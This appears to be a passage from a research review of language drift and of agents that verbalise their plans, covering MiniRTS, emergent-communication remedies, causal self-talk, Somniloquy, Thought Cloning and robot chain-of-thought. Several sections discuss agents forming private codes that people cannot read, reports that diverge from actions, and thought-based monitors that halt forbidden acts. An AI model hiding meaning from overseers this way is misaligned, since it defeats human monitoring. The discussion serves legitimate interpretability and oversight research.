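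Single-task training used one set of rules, one instructor and one executor. Multitask training used three sets of rules, each with its own instructor, and one executor shared by all three. The table gives win rates in per cent against scripted opponents. G, H and J are altered rules.

| Rules | Imitation only | Single-task | Multitask | Single-task, 3× games | Multitask, 3× games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
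| Original | 30.3 | 65.7 | 76.5 | 86.9 | 90.6 |
| G | 11.6 | 73.0 | 75.7 | 74.1 | 77.6 |
| H | 26.2 | 82.2 | 79.4 | 91.4 | 83.5 |
| J | 14.6 | 87.2 | 91.2 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

Reinforcement learning made the agent far stronger in every case. Multitask training usually did better than single-task training with the same number of games under each set of rules, but not under H.

However, the multitask executor learns from three sets of rules at once. With the standard 15,000 games under each, it plays 45,000 in total, as many as a single-task executor with triple the training. When the totals match, single-task training does better under three of the four sets of rules, by 86.9% to 76.5% under the original ones. Multitask training needs fewer games under each set of rules, but these results don't show that it produces a stronger executor from the same total number of games.

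### Did the commands keep their meaning?

The instructor could still choose only from the 500 human-written commands, so none of its commands could look like gibberish. Any drift would have to appear as a mismatch between a normal-looking command and what the executor did with it. Jacob and colleagues looked for this mismatch in two ways.

First, they gave each executor an instructor it had not trained with. If an executor and its instructor have developed a private code, the executor should do badly with an instructor that does not use it. One replacement instructor had learned only by imitating people. The others had trained under altered rule sets D, E and F. All the executors in this test had trained under the original rules, and the multitask executor had also trained under two altered sets.

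| Replacement instructor | Single-task executor | Multitask executor | Single-task, 3× games | Multitask, 3× games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, original rules | 48.4 | 60.7 | 59.2 | 67.2 |
| Trained for rules D | 74.8 | 88.3 | 85.9 | 89.1 |
| Trained for rules E | 57.5 | 72.9 | 68.7 | 76.6 |
| Trained for rules F | 73.2 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 92.3 |

The multitask executor won more often with every replacement. It stayed ahead when the total number of games was the same, but the gap shrank from at least 12 percentage points to between 1.5 and 4.2.

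A win rate reflects skill as well as understanding. Under the original rules, the single-task executor won 65.7% of its games with its own instructor and 48.4% with the imitation instructor. Some of that drop may come from drift, and some from the imitation instructor's weaker strategy. An executor could also do well in this test by playing sensibly regardless of the command.

Jacob and colleagues checked for that by sending the multitask executor random commands under rules D. It won 33.2% of its games with random commands, 41% with an instructor trained for a different set of rules, and 88.3% with the instructor trained for rules D. So the multitask executor depends heavily on suitable commands, despite the bypass through the game state. They report this check only for the multitask executor, so it is harder to tell how much the single-task executor depends on its text.

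The second measure compares the type of unit a command names with the type the executor trains. Jacob and colleagues sent random commands to each executor and kept the cases where a build or train command named a type of unit and the executor then trained a unit. For each type named, they calculated the probability that the executor trained each type, then added up the probabilities for all mismatched pairs. An executor that always trained the named type would score zero. The total was 2.98 for the single-task executor and 1.98 for the multitask one.

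Multitask training therefore seems to have reduced drift, though some mismatch remained. Some of the mismatch may have causes other than drift. For example, a random command might ask for a unit that the agent has no building to produce. The comparison also leaves out the imitation-trained executor, so it doesn't show how much of the mismatch existed before reinforcement learning.

The meaning of "swordman" shifted more than that of other words. Jacob and colleagues suggest that this is because spearmen are slightly stronger overall under the original rules, so an executor that trains a spearman when told to train a swordman wins a little more often. A misreading in MiniRTS can therefore help the agent win, whereas in the button game the swapped code earns no more reward than ordinary English and the agents reach it only because of where they start. Training the multitask executor under rules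 that change which units are strong may limit this drift, because a misreading that helps under one set of rules can hurt under another.

### Other ways to prevent drift

Drift has also been a problem in *emergent communication*, which *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) defines as learning to communicate by interacting with other agents on shared tasks. Several researchers in this field start with agents that already know some English and try to keep that English from drifting.

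Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, used a translation game in which one agent translates French into English and a second translates that English into German. The reward depends only on the German. Because every sentence has a reference translation, the researchers could measure how far the English had drifted. They used BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100.

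Training on the reward raised the German score from 16.3 to 24.5 and lowered the English score from 27.2 to 12.4. The agents also gave words new meanings. In one run, the first agent wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 cases where the reference had "child". The second agent correctly translated "punk" as the German word for a child, though nothing in the training data connected the two words.

Lee and colleagues added two terms to the first agent's reward:

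R = log p(German | English) + β₁ log p(English) + β₂ log p(image | English)

The second term comes from a language model and rewards text that looks like English. The third comes from a model that matches captions to pictures, and rewards text that fits the picture the French sentence describes. With a language model trained on Wikipedia, the second term alone brought the English score back up to 21.6. Adding the third term raised it to 23.7, and the German score reached 27.9.

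Most of the recovery in BLEU thus came from the language-model term. It made substitutions like "a punk sitting on a rock" rarer but didn't eliminate them, because they can still be good English. Lee and colleagues found none once they added the pictures. This remedy needs something outside the text that shows what the text should mean. For a command like "attack with dragon", that would have to be a record of what people do when they receive it.

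Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, counter drift without pictures by periodically retraining the writer. In each cycle, they copy the current agent, called the student, to make a teacher. The teacher trains on the reward, drifting a little, and then writes messages for many examples. The student briefly learns to imitate these messages, and then the cycle repeats. The idea is that brief imitation passes on regular patterns more easily than quirks, so the student picks up what the teacher learned about the task but few of its quirks.

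In the same translation game, this cycle raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level. Ordinary reward training raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. The student's English was usually more fluent than its teacher's, as the idea predicts. But the cycle holds back drift only while it runs. When Lu and colleagues stopped it partway through and went back to ordinary training, the English score fell sharply while the German score kept rising.

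The agent can also keep training on human text alongside the reward. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same group, reports that this method can collapse late in training, while the teacher and student cycle makes the agent worse at predicting human text. The paper combines the two methods to reduce both problems.

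Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested several remedies with human listeners. In their game, a speaker describes one of two similar pictures, and a listener has to pick it out. The speaker and an artificial listener train together, and then the speaker plays with people. The table shows how often each listener picked the correct picture in the harder version of the game.

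| How the speaker learned | Artificial partner, % | Human listener, % |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, with no English | 98 | 50 |
| Captioning only | 77 | 78 |
| Captioning, then reward | 82 | 62 |
| Captioning, then reward with a penalty for departing from the original language model | 79 | 69 |
| Captioning and reward at the same time | 94 | 71 |
| Fixed captioning model; reward trains only the choice among its captions | 83 | 86 |

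The speaker that learned without English communicated almost perfectly with its partner, but people given its messages did no better than guessing. Two auxiliary losses helped: a penalty for departing from the original language model and continued training on captions. Even so, people understood speakers trained with them less well than one that had learned only to write captions, without playing the game.

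The best results came from keeping the captioning model unchanged. It generates 20 candidate captions, and a separate component learns which one to send. The MiniRTS instructor also picks from a set of ready-made sentences.

Agents can develop a private code even when they only choose among sentences written by people. In experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues, the speaker could send only captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When the reward trained only the choice of caption, the artificial listener picked the right picture 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When it also trained the networks that both agents used to process the pictures, the artificial listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one game, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A human could only guess,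 but the artificial listener chose correctly. The two agents had given the sentence some extra meaning, perhaps about the colour of the hat or the brightness of the picture. Lazaridou and colleagues call this *pragmatic drift*, and checks on grammar or truth cannot detect it.

Since the speaker and listener develop such codes by learning together, one solution is to keep one of them fixed. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained some speakers with a fixed listener that had learned from human captions. The human score of the speaker with the language-model penalty rose from 69% to 75%, and the best caption chooser's rose from 86% to 87%. The score of the speaker that learned captioning and the game at the same time fell from 71% to 68%.

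The instructor can also be a pretrained language model. In the MiniRTS experiments of *Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), such a model writes the agent's goals from a prompt that explains how to gather resources and build units. Pretraining supplies the model's English, but the researchers helped with the strategy by designing the prompts using the enemy's true choice of units, which an ordinary player would have to discover by scouting.

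## Agents that put their beliefs and plans into words

The MiniRTS agent was built with an instructor between the game and the units to issue commands. Most reinforcement-learning agents have no such component. They keep what they have seen in a hidden state and act on it directly. To find out what one of them expects or plans, a researcher can add a *decoder*, a network that turns the hidden state into something readable. The agent can then take this report as an input before it acts again. If the report goes only to the people watching, it cannot affect what the agent does.

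### Five requirements for a report

*Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022) lists five properties that a method for explaining an agent should have. Its explanations should be *grounded* in terms people already understand. The method should be *flexible* enough to produce categories, graphs or sentences. It should be *minimally interfering*, since developers are unlikely to adopt anything that hurts performance, and *scalable* to networks of any size. Finally, the explanations should be *faithful*.

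An ordinary decoder meets the first four requirements but not the last, because it can show that the hidden state contains some information but not that the agent uses it. For example, a delivery robot's hidden state might record the colour of every door it passes, and a decoder could report the colours correctly even if the robot steers by distance alone.

Roy and colleagues distinguish two degrees of faithfulness. A report has *correlational faithfulness* if the agent's behaviour fits it, and *causal faithfulness* if changing the report changes the behaviour to fit the new version. Causal faithfulness is a demanding form of dependence on the text, because the behaviour has to change in the way the words indicate.

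### Making the agent use its own report

The simplest way to connect a report to behaviour is to feed it back to the agent. Let m_t be the hidden state at step t, z_t the report decoded from it, and x_{t+1} the next observation. The agent then computes its next hidden state as

m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, z_t, m_t)

and chooses its action from that. But the report comes from m_t, so it contains nothing that the agent lacks. An agent that ignores its reports can earn just as much reward.

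*Causal self-talk* (CST) takes away some of the agent's memory during training. It replaces m_t with the hidden state from an earlier step t′ of the same episode, but keeps the current report:

m′_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, z_t, m_{t′})

The agent has now lost whatever it learned between t′ and t, and can recover it only from the report or by looking again. In the experiments, t′ was always 0, so the agent went back to its state at the start of the episode.

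Roy and colleagues tried three ways of training the agent to use the report after a reset. In CST-RL, the agent is reset with a probability of 3% at each step and carries on acting from the reset state, and ordinary reinforcement learning rewards it for doing well. CST-MR and CST-PD simulate the resets in recorded episodes instead. CST-MR (memory reconstruction) trains the agent to rebuild the hidden state it would have had without the reset. CST-PD (policy distillation) trains it to choose the actions it would have chosen without the reset.

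CST-PD therefore directly targets reports that reproduce the agent's current behaviour. CST-RL favours the reports that lead to the most reward, which may not reproduce that behaviour.

### Ducks in four rooms

The test environment is a simulated 3D building with five rooms, each with walls of a different colour. In a task called DaxDucks, the agent starts in the middle room, and each of the four outer rooms contains an identical-looking duck. Each duck has one of four tags: "dax", "gavagai", "kleeg" or "plork". An instruction such as "Collect a gavagai" tells the agent which duck to touch, but the agent can read a duck's tag only by entering the room and looking at it. Touching any duck ends the trial, and the agent earns a reward if it chose correctly. It then returns to the middle room with a new instruction. The ducks usually keep their tags between trials, but there is a 10% chance of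 a shuffle, so the agent has to remember where each tag is and update its memory when the tags move.

The reports came in two formats. In the *one-hot* format, the report is four lists of numbers, one per tag, each with a single 1 marking the room where that tag should be. In the language format, the agent generates a sentence such as "The gavagai is in the blue room." Every target sentence follows this template. Since the instruction already supplies the tag, the sentence is readable English but adds only a choice among four rooms, or 2 bits.

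In both formats, the decoder learned to match the ducks' true positions, which the simulator supplied. Its only input was the hidden state, so its reports could draw only on information in the agent's memory.

To test causal faithfulness, Roy and colleagues started each trial by inserting a report that the required duck was in a random room, then recorded whether the agent went there next. With an ordinary decoder, the report cannot influence the agent. Feeding the report back without training on resets raised the success rate only slightly above chance. In the one-hot format, all three forms of CST raised it substantially.

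Reports written as sentences worked less well than one-hot reports. CST-RL had a strong effect and CST-PD a moderate one, but CST-MR either disrupted the agent's learning or failed to make the reports matter. Roy and colleagues suggest that the one-hot reports did better because each covers all four tags, while a sentence covers only one.

They also used the reports to help the agent. In this test, the tags moved on every trial, so the agent's memory of their positions was useless, but the inserted report gave the correct room. Agents trained with CST could use the report to earn more reward, and CST-RL again worked best. Roy and colleagues caution that this may be partly due to the task, in which an accurate report is also the most useful one.

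In all these interventions, an inserted report takes effect only if the researchers also reset the agent's hidden state to the start of the episode. In normal operation, the hidden state still contains the duck's position, so the agent can use that information without going through the report. The interventions therefore show only that the agent has learned to act on its report when it has no other memory to use, not that it always relies on the report.

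Resetting to the start also requires the report to contain everything from the episode that matters for behaviour. This is possible with four ducks, but Roy and colleagues call it unrealistic in more complex environments. They propose resetting to later points in the episode, so that the agent learns to combine a report with the rest of its memory.

### A plan translated before the agent acts

A household robot told to clean a room may plan to throw something away, and a list of its motor commands would not make this clear. *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) presents Somniloquy, an algorithm that describes what an agent plans to do and what it expects to happen as a result.

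Somniloquy builds on Dreamer, a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms that learn a *world model*, a network that predicts how the world will change. To plan, the policy chooses an action based on Dreamer's current hidden state, called the *latent state*. The world model then predicts the next latent state, and the process repeats. After 16 steps, the agent has a plan made entirely of numbers, which a transformer describes one word at a time.

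The transformer learns from sequences of latent states paired with correct descriptions. Barker and Leonetti wrote a rule-based narrator for each environment, which uses the simulator's true state to describe what happened in each stretch of recorded experience. Only training and evaluation require the narrator. The full training loss is

L = L_world + β × L_trans

where L_world is the world model's usual loss, L_trans is the error in predicting the narrator's words, and β is 10.

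The gradient of L_trans changes the world model as well as the translator. If the world model gives nearly the same latent state to an agent holding wood and an agent holding stone, but the narrator distinguishes them, the translator will make mistakes and the gradient will push the two latent states apart. For comparison, Barker and Leonetti also trained a version that blocks this gradient, so the translator has to work with the latent states Dreamer learns on its own.

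They tested the method in three environments. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game in which the agent earns rewards for achievements such as harvesting wood. AI2THOR is a realistic home simulator, where the agent had to pick up as many different objects in a kitchen as it could. The third was a grid whose teleporters send the agent to a random location from a fixed set.

### Does the translation match the plan?

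A latent plan has no reference translation, so Barker and Leonetti had the agent carry out the plan and the narrator describe the result. They then compared this description with the translation of the plan using BLEU, scored here from 0 to 1. The score was high throughout training in Crafter, but lower and more variable in AI2THOR.

This score cannot distinguish a bad translation from a bad prediction. If the agent expects to pick up a cup but drops it, an accurate translation of the plan will get a low score. Translations may also score higher for using predictable phrases, especially in Crafter, where every episode in a training run took place in the same world.

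Because teleporters have random outcomes, even a perfect plan may not match what happens. Barker and Leonetti therefore sampled 30 plans from each starting state and compared how often each outcome appeared in the translations with its true probability. They used *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. For example, if a teleporter leads to two places equally often, but 20 translations mention one and 10 mention the other, the distance is about 0.17. The translations approximated the true probabilities, but the remaining error could again have come from the world model or the translator.

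Training the latent states to be translatable did not appear to reduce reward. In Crafter, it made no significant difference. In AI2THOR, rewards were higher and more consistent when the translation gradient reached the world model, and in the teleporter task they were more consistent. Each condition had five runs, so these gains are tentative. The translations were about as good when the gradient did not reach the world model.

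*Tell Me Why! Explanations Support Learning Relational and Causal Structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022) had already suggested that descriptions and explanations can help agents learn and generalise. In Somniloquy, the narrator's sentences contain facts about the simulator's true state. The benefit may come from those facts rather than from language itself, and they might have helped just as much in another format.

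### The agent does not read the description

Somniloquy's policy chooses each action from the latent state alone, and neither the policy nor the world model receives the translated plan as an input. Switching off the translator after training, or replacing "harvest wood" with "attack zombie" in its output, would therefore leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, however accurate the original text was. A person who dislikes the plan can stop the agent but cannot change the plan by editing the text.

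The same is true of other explanations that the agent does not read, and researchers have to check them by other means. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent choosing one forest over another because of what it expects to find there. To test faithfulness, the paper compares the agent's estimates of how good each state is with estimates from the models behind the explanations. The average error over nine runs was 3.13%. This is good evidence that the models' estimates are close to the agent's, but it does not test whether a phrase such as "fearing for its health" describes those estimates fairly.

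There can be good reasons to keep text out of planning, because a small model can lose most of what it has learned when it has to put every prediction into words. *Imagine, Don't Narrate* tested three models with 117 to 350 million parameters on predicting how factors such as trust change during an interaction. All three learned the dynamics internally, but their text had lost 89–100% of the signal by the fifth step. Larger models might lose less.

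Text has more influence in Somniloquy when it supplies the reward. In another experiment, an agent explored a gridworld at random for 50,000 steps. Barker and Leonetti then froze the world model and the translator, and trained new policies entirely inside the world model. A policy earned a reward the first time the translation of its imagined states described it as having reached a goal, such as the red key.

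After 100 updates, the policies for all four goals succeeded every time in the real gridworld. Testing them there was important because a policy could also have earned the reward by finding states that the translator wrongly described as reaching the goal. Changing the translator would have changed what these policies learned, but once trained, they too act from latent states without reading any text.

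### Generating the statement and the action together

A single model can also produce the report and the action in one output. *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) does this for a robot arm that pushes coloured blocks around a board. A vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters receives a camera image and a long-term goal, such as "surround the yellow heart with the others". It generates both a sentence describing the next step and two tokens that specify a movement across the board. Each token stands for a small range, or bin, of movement in one dimension.

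The model learned by imitating recorded movements and their captions. Each token it generates can depend on the tokens before it. If the sentence comes first, it can influence the movement, although the model can also go directly from the image to the movement. If the movement comes first, the sentence is only a read-out. It comes too late to affect that movement, and it can't affect the next one because the next request contains a new image and the original goal but not the previous sentence.

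Wulff and colleagues tried both orders, movement first and sentence first. They measured the *cosine similarity* between the model's movement and the expert's, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles and −1 for opposite directions. The average was 0.038 with the movement first and 0.011 with the sentence first, while the mean squared error was the same. The researchers concluded that putting the movement first makes the movement more accurate. But both similarities are close to zero, so neither model matched the expert's direction well.

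They also compared models that generated only a movement with models that generated a sentence first. The table shows cosine similarity.

| Set-up | Movement only | Sentence, then movement |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bins | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| 50 bins, with pretraining on questions about robot tasks | 0.011 | 0.160 |
| 10 bins | 0.006 | 0.145 |

Generating a sentence helped in two of these three set-ups. The sentence may have guided the movement, or learning to predict captions may have improved the network that produces both. Learning to predict captions also improved the image classifiers that Mu and colleagues trained without a text bottleneck. Editing the sentence before the model generates the movement would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiments compare only the outputs.

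It can be hard to judge whether a model's words and movement agree. In one example, the caption was "place green circle diagonal to the green star", and the model wrote "move green circle towards center". Wulff and colleagues point out that these might refer to the same place, but the expert's and the model's movement tokens correspond to directions about 55 degrees apart. Without the image, we cannot tell whether the model's movement contradicts its own sentence or just differs from the expert's. The researchers acknowledge that training a model to produce both a sentence and a movement does not guarantee that the two will match.

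### What gives a report its meaning?

Feeding a report back to the agent can make its behaviour depend on the report, but it does not ensure that the words keep their usual meanings. Suppose Roy and colleagues had trained the CST-RL agent on reward alone, without teaching the decoder the true positions of the ducks. Four room names can be paired with four rooms in 24 ways, and the agent would earn the same reward with any of them if it wrote and read using the same pairing, as with the swapped phrases in the button game. Only one of the 24 pairings gives every room its usual name, so a person reading the reports would be misled by the other 23.

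The simulator's labels favour the ordinary pairing because they train the decoder to write "blue" when the duck is in the blue room. After a reset, the agent then does best by reading "blue" the same way. The intervention test also checks for this pairing, since the agent succeeds only if it goes to the room named in the inserted report.

Rewards and labels could also conflict. For example, the agent might have a battery and need to remember after a reset whether it is low, with room in its template only for a duck's position. It could then earn more reward by naming a particular wrong room whenever the battery is low. The labels penalise this, so the result would depend on how heavily training weights the reward and the labels. Using a room's name to signal a low battery would be a form of semantic drift, and the reset would create the incentive for it.

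Labels are also harder to obtain for goals than for ducks, because a simulator records where every duck is but not what the agent is trying to achieve. Roy and colleagues expect that their method could cover goals and plans with the right training data, but they leave open how well it works with fewer labels or in unfamiliar situations. Somniloquy offers a partial solution for plans, since its narrator can label what the agent went on to do. Combining such labels with memory resets could teach the agent the ordinary meaning of its descriptions and give it a reason to use them.

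A report can influence behaviour and still be wrong. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate a language model's internal states into text. In some examples, editing the text changed the model's output, yet the translations could contain false claims. The post recommends checking them independently and warns that rewarding translations that look harmless would encourage models to satisfy the reader.

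Researchers can instead reward the accuracy of the text. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds a detail to a prompt, records whether the model's decision changes, and trains the model to mention the detail in its explanation if and only if it changed the decision. For example, if adding a patient's job to a medical case changes the diagnosis, the explanation should mention the job. This ties the explanation to a cause that researchers can verify, but it checks only whether the detail appears. An explanation would still pass if it said the job made the diagnosis less likely when the job made it more likely.

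## Agents and robots trained to write a thought before each action

People demonstrating a task can say what they are trying to do as they go, but a simulator cannot label an agent's intentions. *Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) proposed training agents to imitate both the demonstrators' words and their actions. It suggested eventually using online videos, many of which show people thinking aloud while they play a game or do another task. The first test used a simple game world, where a program could supply both the words and the actions.

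### One loss for the thought, another for the action

The agent has a *thought generator* and an *action generator*. At each step, the thought generator takes in the mission, everything the agent has observed so far and its earlier thoughts, and writes a short sentence such as "open red door to explore". The action generator takes in the mission, the observations and the new thought, and picks an action. It could bypass the thought by working out the action from the mission and the observations alone.

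Training adds up the following loss over every step t of a demonstration:

L_t = −α log π_T(thought_t | mission, observations, earlier thoughts) − log π_A(action_t | mission, observations, thought_t)

The first term is large when the thought generator assigns a low probability to the demonstrator's thought, and the second is large when the demonstrator's action gets a low probability. Hu and Clune set α to 2. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to the demonstrator's thought and 0.8 to the demonstrator's action, the loss for that step is 2 × 0.69 + 0.22, or about 1.61.

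Picking a word is a discrete choice, so gradients from the action loss can't pass back through it to the thought generator. The generator therefore learns its words only from the demonstrations. In MiniRTS, the reward for winning created an incentive to develop a private code. Learning only from demonstrations removes that incentive.

The game world, BabyAI, is a grid of nine rooms containing coloured balls, keys, boxes and doors. The agent sees only the 7×7 squares in front of it and cannot see through walls. A typical mission is to put a key next to the blue ball and pick up the green key, which may mean searching several closed rooms. BabyAI comes with a hand-coded solver that plans each mission. Hu and Clune used fixed rules to turn the solver's current sub-goal into a written thought, and recorded a million episodes in which every action was paired with a thought. The thoughts include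 the purpose of an action as well as the action itself, since an agent might open a red door either to complete its mission or to explore. To imitate the messiness of real narration, they also inserted occasional runs of random actions paired with a random thought.

### What the thoughts added

The natural comparison is *behaviour cloning*, in which an agent imitates only the actions. The table shows success rates on new levels, with the standard deviation over five runs.

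| Training | Parameters, millions | Episodes, millions | Success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 20.6 | 1 | 91.2 ± 0.9 |
| Actions only, larger network, more episodes | 83.9 | 2 | 92.7 ± 1.0 |
| Thought Cloning network, no thought labels | 82.5 | 1 | 65.5 ± 12.4 |
| Thought Cloning | 82.5 | 1 | 96.2 ± 0.8 |

Thought Cloning cut the failure rate from 8.8% to 3.8%. It also did much better than behaviour cloning on missions longer or more complicated than those in training.

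In the third row, the thought generator passed a vector to the action generator instead of words, and the action loss trained both. This version did far worse than plain behaviour cloning, so the network seems hard to train without labels for the thought generator's output. The larger network that learned from actions alone is a better baseline, and Thought Cloning beat it by 3.5 points.

The thought labels also contain the solver's current sub-goal, which the other agents never receive. Hu and Clune reply that using this extra information is the point of the method, because people's narration is often available for free. That is a reasonable reply, but the experiment doesn't show that the sub-goals had to be sentences. A list of symbols with the same content might have helped as much, and the same was possible with Somniloquy's narrator.

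An early version of the agent never learned to recover from a bad thought, because its action generator had always received the solver's correct thoughts during training. In one test, the agent settled on "pickup blue box to complete putnext mission" at step 53 and was still trying at step 2,880, when time ran out. Switching abruptly to the agent's own thoughts partway through training produced nonsense such as "pickup door door". Hu and Clune noticed both problems by reading the thoughts, and fixed them by gradually reducing the share of correct thoughts.

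### Stopping the agent when it announces a forbidden act

To measure whether thoughts and actions agree, Hu and Clune defined a *Future Action Declaration Score*. It is the fraction of non-navigation actions, such as picking something up or opening a door, that the agent announced in a thought beforehand. Scores were close to perfect, even on missions well outside the training range.

The score excludes turning and walking, which make up most of what the agent does. It also counts only actions that lacked an announcement, so announcing an action and then not taking it does not worsen the score.

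They then used the thoughts for what they call *Precrime Intervention*, in which a monitor halts the agent as soon as it writes a thought about doing something forbidden. They tested three rules, which forbade touching anything red, picking up any ball, and picking up the object that the mission required. Under each rule, halting the agent prevented almost all the forbidden acts. The agent's weights stayed the same, so an operator could choose the rule after training.

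This is a good result for monitorability, but it is little evidence about whether the agent's actions depend on its written thoughts. Halting works whenever the announcement reliably comes before the act, which could happen even if the agent never used the text. The agent also had no reason to conceal anything, since its training didn't penalise announcements. The experiment measured how often forbidden acts occurred, but not how often the agent was halted needlessly.

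Hu and Clune got better evidence of dependence by replacing the agent's thoughts with the solver's. The agent's success rate became nearly perfect at almost every level of difficulty, including levels where it often failed with its own thoughts. Only the source of the thoughts had changed, so the action generator must have been using them. But the solver's thoughts were all helpful, so the experiment doesn't show what the agent would do with a thought that contradicted its mission.

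### Short phrases for a robot arm

Many robots now run on a *vision-language-action model* (VLA). Like the block-pushing model of Wulff and colleagues, a VLA is fine-tuned to output movements as tokens. A standard VLA produces these tokens directly from a camera image and a task.

*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) adds a short movement phrase between the task and the action. The model first receives the image and the task, such as "close pistachio jar", and writes a phrase such as "move arm forward". It then receives the image, the task and the phrase, and outputs the movement. This is a latent language policy, with one 55-billion-parameter network acting as both instructor and executor. The two steps are separate queries, so only the words of the phrase pass from the first to the second. Belkhale and colleagues also tried a version that writes the phrase and the movement in a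 single query. In that version, the movement can also draw on the network's activations from writing the phrase, which may hold details that the phrase leaves out. The two versions performed about equally well on the robot.

Human annotators were unreliable at labelling movements, partly because the camera angle made directions hard to judge. A program therefore wrote the labels from the arm's recorded motion. It named the large components of the motion, largest first, and ignored small ones, which gave labels such as "move arm forward and close gripper". This produced more than 2,500 phrases, so each carries at most about 11 bits. Because the program computes the phrase from the movement, a correct label always fits what the arm did. This method keeps words to their ordinary meaning with little effort, but it works only for text that describes motion, not text that gives a reason.

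In early 2024, Belkhale and colleagues tested RT-H on eight difficult kitchen tasks, with ten trials of each. RT-2, the same kind of model but without a written phrase before each action, succeeded in 25% of trials, and RT-H did 15 percentage points better. When they replaced each phrase with an arbitrary number, RT-H did much worse. It did better when the numbers stood for clusters of similar movements, and on the two jar tasks it did better with these than with phrases. The MiniRTS agent also did worse when it stored its commands as unrelated symbols.

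Much of RT-H's remaining error came from choosing the wrong phrase. On the more varied part of the data, the squared error in predicting the demonstrators' movements was 27.7 for RT-2 and 23.6 for RT-H. When RT-H was given the correct phrase, its error fell to 17.8.

### Correcting the phrase

A person watching the robot can type a different phrase, which goes straight into the second query. When people did this as needed, the robot succeeded at nearly every task, including opening and closing the jar.

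The robot also followed phrases that were unusual for the task. It could pull a napkin from its dispenser by moving "right and down" or "up and backward", depending on what the person typed. It would even move its arm away from a jar while closing it, if told to. Belkhale and colleagues present these as examples, without success rates. But the examples test whether the robot's actions depend on the text more directly than helpful corrections do, because the image and the task give the robot no reason to back away from the jar.

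The robot's actions still depend heavily on the image, which bypasses the text. The phrase "move arm forward" sets the general direction, and the robot uses the image to determine the rest of the movement. Given that phrase, the arm tilted slightly when it was reaching for the napkin and turned its gripper when it had to avoid a cereal dispenser.

Corrections also make good training data. Belkhale and colleagues collected 30 corrected episodes for each task and retrained the model to write better phrases, changing the mapping from phrases to movements as little as a shared network allows. The retrained model scored 50 percentage points higher than an RT-2 that had learned from the same number of episodes with hand-steered corrections. RT-2 got worse with these corrections, dropping from 25% to 13%. The researchers suspect that the hand-steered movements were too unlike those RT-2 had learned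 from. A typed phrase avoids this problem because the robot still produces the movement itself.

### A chain from the task to the movement

In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a robot to write the reasons for a movement as well as a phrase like "move right". Before each movement, their model restates the task, plans the steps, picks the current step and names a direction. Here is a lightly condensed example from a robot that was holding a carrot.

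| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Task | Put the carrot in the red bowl |
| Plan | Move to the carrot; grasp it; move to the red bowl; release it |
| Sub-task | The robot has grasped the carrot, so move to the red bowl |
| Movement | The red bowl is to the right of the robot, so move right |

The model then outputs the action tokens. If the arm went left instead, a reader could check whether the model had misjudged the step, got the bowl's location wrong or departed from its text. The model's training data contained no reasoning for this type of robot, so writing in this form carries over between robots.

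The model also writes the pixel position of the gripper and a box around each object. These additions make the reasoning "embodied", meaning the text has to agree with what the camera shows. They also make it long, at about 350 tokens per movement compared with 7 for the same model without reasoning. As with RT-H, the named direction leaves out most of the detail of a movement. It comes from a list of 729 labels, so it can carry at most 9.5 bits, while seven tokens with 256 possible values each can carry 56.

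Zawalski and colleagues needed reasoning for 2.5 million recorded steps, far too many for people to annotate. They had one model describe each scene, another find the objects, and a program name the movements, much as in RT-H. They then gave the results to Google's Gemini and asked it for reasoning that would justify each movement. The training text is therefore a rationalisation, because Gemini wrote it knowing what the arm had done, and the people who originally steered the arm may have had other reasons. The trained robot has to write its text before it moves, but that doesn't guarantee that the text determines the movement.

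The following success rates date from July 2024, when OpenVLA, the base model, was the strongest open vision-language-action (VLA) model. Each model ran 314 trials on a real robot arm, some with a camera view like the one in training and the rest with a new view. The standard errors are about four percentage points.

| Model | Familiar view, % | New view, % |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, no reasoning | 44 | 30 |
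| RT-2-X, no reasoning, larger and with more robot data | 47 | 48 |
| Reasoning about sub-tasks only | 48 | 48 |
| Full embodied chain of thought | 66 | 64 |

Plans and sub-tasks alone made little difference in the familiar view but helped a good deal in the new one. Adding movements and positions gave another 16 to 18 points. This is a small problem for the idea of a natural-language bottleneck, because some of the most useful text may be coordinates that few people could check by reading.

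### Editing the robot's reasoning

Reading the text helped explain some failures. In one trial, the robot had to pick up a screwdriver, but it labeled a hammer "screwdriver" in its text and reached for the hammer. Zawalski and colleagues caution that the model could write one plan and carry out another, although they found that the text and the movements often matched closely.

On three of the hardest types of task, the robot succeeded only 32% of the time without help. In a second set of trials, a person could interrupt once per episode with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to take account of the remark, and the robot acted on the new text for five steps. This raised the success rate by 48 percentage points. OpenVLA and RT-2-X gained less from a similar correction, which they received as a change to their instructions.

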